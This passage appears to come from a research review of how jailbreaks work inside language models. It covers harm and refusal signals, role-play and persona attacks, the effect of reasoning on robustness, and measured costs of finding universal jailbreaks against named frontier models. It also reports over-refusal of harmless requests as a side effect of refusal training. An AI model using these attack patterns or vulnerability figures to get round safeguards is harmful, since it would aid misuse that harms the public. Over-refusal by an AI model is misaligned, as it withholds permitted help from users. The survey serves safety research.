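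Ball and colleagues then took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted the directions one at a time while the model answered. On average, fewer than 5% of the jailbreaks still worked in those four models, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random direction. Even the direction derived from computer-generated nonsense strings stopped every jailbreak in the sample, including those written in ordinary English, when it was subtracted in the three models where they tried it.

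The effect that successful jailbreaks share seems to be largely that they weaken the models' signal of harm. They made the models' activity less similar to a harmfulness direction. When Ball and colleagues removed that direction from the jailbreak directions and repeated the test, between 30% and 58% of the jailbreaks survived in six of the seven models. Removing it made little difference in the seventh, MPT 7B.

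The transfer results are less conclusive than they look, because any strong push toward refusal might stop most jailbreaks, however they work. Adding the harmfulness direction makes these models refuse even harmless questions, and subtracting a jailbreak direction partly does the same. How much a jailbreak weakened the harm signal also didn't predict how often it worked. Jailbreaks that involved poems were among those that weakened it most, but they worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. An evil persona hardly changed the signal in a Qwen model and worked 96% of the time.

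Chua and colleagues found clearer differences between jailbreaks, partly because they measured harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues had done. In Llama 3.1 8B, a jailbreak that assigned the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Reworded requests suppressed the harm signal. Requests disguised as programming tasks suppressed both and looked almost like harmless requests.

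With the reworded requests, the refusal signal stayed active, but the model still answered. Either the signal doesn't determine the outcome by itself, or the measurement at that layer missed something. For both the persona and the rewording, the two signals became strong again once the model was writing its answer. By then it had already started to comply, which fits the evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response.

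Chua and colleagues' attempt to link recognition with refusal supports their account in one respect. In Llama, the training cut the success rate of jailbreaks based on persuasion from 65.5% to 1%, but it cut the rate for requests disguised as programming tasks only from 35% to 29%, because linking the signals can't help much when neither is active. However, much of the overall improvement didn't depend on linking. Ordinary refusal training on the same examples lowered the average success rate from 43% to 15.7%, compared with 9.2% when the signals were linked. Linking had a clearer advantage on harmless requests. In one test, the model wrongly refused 3.5% of them, compared with 23.9% after ordinary refusal training.

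Both studies found that many jailbreaks weaken a model's recognition of harm. Their results differ on personas, which reduced the harm signal for Ball and colleagues but not for Chua and colleagues. Ball and colleagues took their harmfulness direction from the end of the prompt, so it may have included some of the inclination to refuse. When they averaged over the whole prompt instead, the reductions were smaller in most models. *NeuroBreak* (2025), which describes a tool for examining jailbreaks, suggests a middle position. An expert who used the tool concluded that some families of jailbreak make models fail in the same way, while rewritten requests make them fail in a different way.

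These results only partly match the predictions from criminology. Rewording a request weakened the model's harm signal, as situational action theory suggested a persuasive excuse would, but so did nonsense strings, which the theory did not suggest. The restraint view predicted that nonsense could work as well as a good story. It did in Vicuna 13B, where the strings succeeded 86% of the time and the evil persona 84%, but not in MPT 7B, where the figures were 13% and 65%.

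### Whether role-play replaces the character

Role-play is the best place to look for a change of character, because the user asks for one. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They measured how differently a model represented the two, both at the request and just before the answer.

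Suppose that without role-play, the difference between the paired requests measures 10 units both at the request and just before the answer. With role-play, it might be 9 at the request and 3 just before the answer. The model would still represent the harm, but little of that information would reach the point where it starts to respond. Chowdhury and colleagues found this pattern in three model families. The difference just before the answer was smaller when role-play overcame a refusal than when the model kept refusing. Reversing some of these internal changes restored refusals, so the smaller difference probably helps cause the failure.

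The models seem to recognize the harm and fail to refuse, but that doesn't rule out a change of character. A model playing a harmful character could still recognize harm, just as an actor playing a poisoner knows that poison kills. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't measure whether the models had moved away from the Assistant persona. Zhong and Li's experiments suggest that a compliant persona can itself weaken refusal.

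The available repairs suggest that character and refusal may be partly separate. Refusals returned when the changes that Chowdhury and colleagues found were reversed. When Lu and colleagues moved role-playing models back toward the Assistant, the models mostly gave harmless answers instead of refusing. A direct test would apply both repairs to the same jailbreaks and measure the character and refusal signals each time.

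Chowdhury and colleagues also split each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tried all eight combinations. A part that did little by itself could have a large effect when combined with the others. Describing an unscrupulous character is therefore not always enough to make a model act like one.

### Whether thinking first makes a model harder to jailbreak

Self-control in people often means stopping to think, and many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If a jailbreak works by getting a model to answer before it can restrain itself, more reasoning should help. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that as OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks fell toward zero, with some important exceptions. The models had no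 special training against the attacks.

Reasoning may help most when the harm is hard to see. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on harmful purposes that were either stated or only implied. On average, the models responded safely at least 95% of the time when the purpose was stated, but only 40% to 60% of the time when they had to infer it. On one set of implied requests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b responded safely 7% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, 60% at the middle one and 76% at the highest. Its rate of failing to spot the harm fell from 72.7% to 21.7% and then 13.0%. More reasoning seems to have improved the model's recognition of harm, which is different from strengthening its restraint.

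Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, doubt that most of this reasoning is real deliberation. They trained a probe on the activity of four open models at the first token of their reasoning. Given one request that a model would refuse and one that it would answer, the probe could tell which was which 84% to 95% of the time. They also cut the reasoning off partway and let the model finish several times. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth. About 74% of the passages that read like a change of mind came when the model was already almost certain to refuse or answer.

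Turning reasoning on made three of the four models more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and made gpt-oss-20b more likely to refuse both. None of the four became better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Their behavior mostly resembles habit, whether the habit is to answer or to refuse.

In other studies, too, the effect of reasoning depends on the model and the setting. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models that already resist attacks well, which might explain why it helped OpenAI's models more than some others. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a study in which skipping the reasoning improved a model's defenses. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning can protect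 smaller open models, but consistently makes models less robust if attackers can access the reasoning. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to write something harmful before it reaches a safe final answer.

### How well current models resist

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but the work was taking longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many requests, had gone from taking minutes to taking several hours.

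*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models in summer 2026 on requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons and cyberattacks. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas. Of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one this way would cost an attacker about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. When an expert chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini.

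None of the 1,500 was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for either model would cost at least $14,200 in any one area, if one exists among attacks of this kind. They left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can work better against strong defenses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 reports no jailbreak of critical severity, though the model's results on harmful requests were mixed.

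Without a jailbreak, the models that Timm and colleagues tested judged almost all of the requests harmful and refused them. Grok and Gemini could therefore recognize the harm in a plain request, but presenting the request differently easily got around that recognition.

Resistance also varies by subject within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology but many in the other areas. Gottfredson and Hirschi's single general trait would not produce such a gap. Davies attributes improvements in safeguards to companies' effort and investment, not to more capable models. Test results in *aiXamine* (2026) are consistent with this. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 99 out of 100 for resistance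 to attacks that adapt to the model's replies, while GPT-5 scored 75 and Gemini 3 scored 20.

Some of that effort goes into safeguards outside the model. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5 that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. With such safeguards, a system may produce little harmful output even if the model itself has little restraint. Public safety depends on how the whole system behaves, but testing the whole system can't show how restrained the model is. The results also depend on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model's safeguards soon after its release, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak.

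### Why a jailbreak reveals ability but not inclination

A few paragraphs of role-play can't teach a model organic chemistry, so a model that then gives accurate instructions must already have had the knowledge, or enough related knowledge to work them out. This doesn't follow when the prompt contains the dangerous information, as the experiments with filtered models showed. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which tested 28 jailbreaks, reports that the strongest models keep their abilities, although a jailbreak could in principle damage a model's thinking while removing the refusal.

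A successful jailbreak doesn't show that a model is inclined to cause harm, because the user chooses the harmful goal and then adds whatever will get the model to pursue it. If a pharmacist falls for a very good forged prescription, that shows that the shop stocks the drug and that its checks can fail, but not that she wants to supply addicts. How good the forgery had to be is some evidence of how careful she is. Similarly, the $58 it takes to jailbreak Grok is a measure of how strong its safeguards are, not of whether it would offer a weapon design unasked.

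A jailbreak could be some evidence of inclination if the model went beyond what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks a jailbroken model for a fake product review, and the model also suggests poisoning a competitor's customers. The user did not supply that idea, so researchers would have to look for its source in the model's training or in the character the prompt assigned. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to stop refusing, and those models showed little unprompted malice of this kind.
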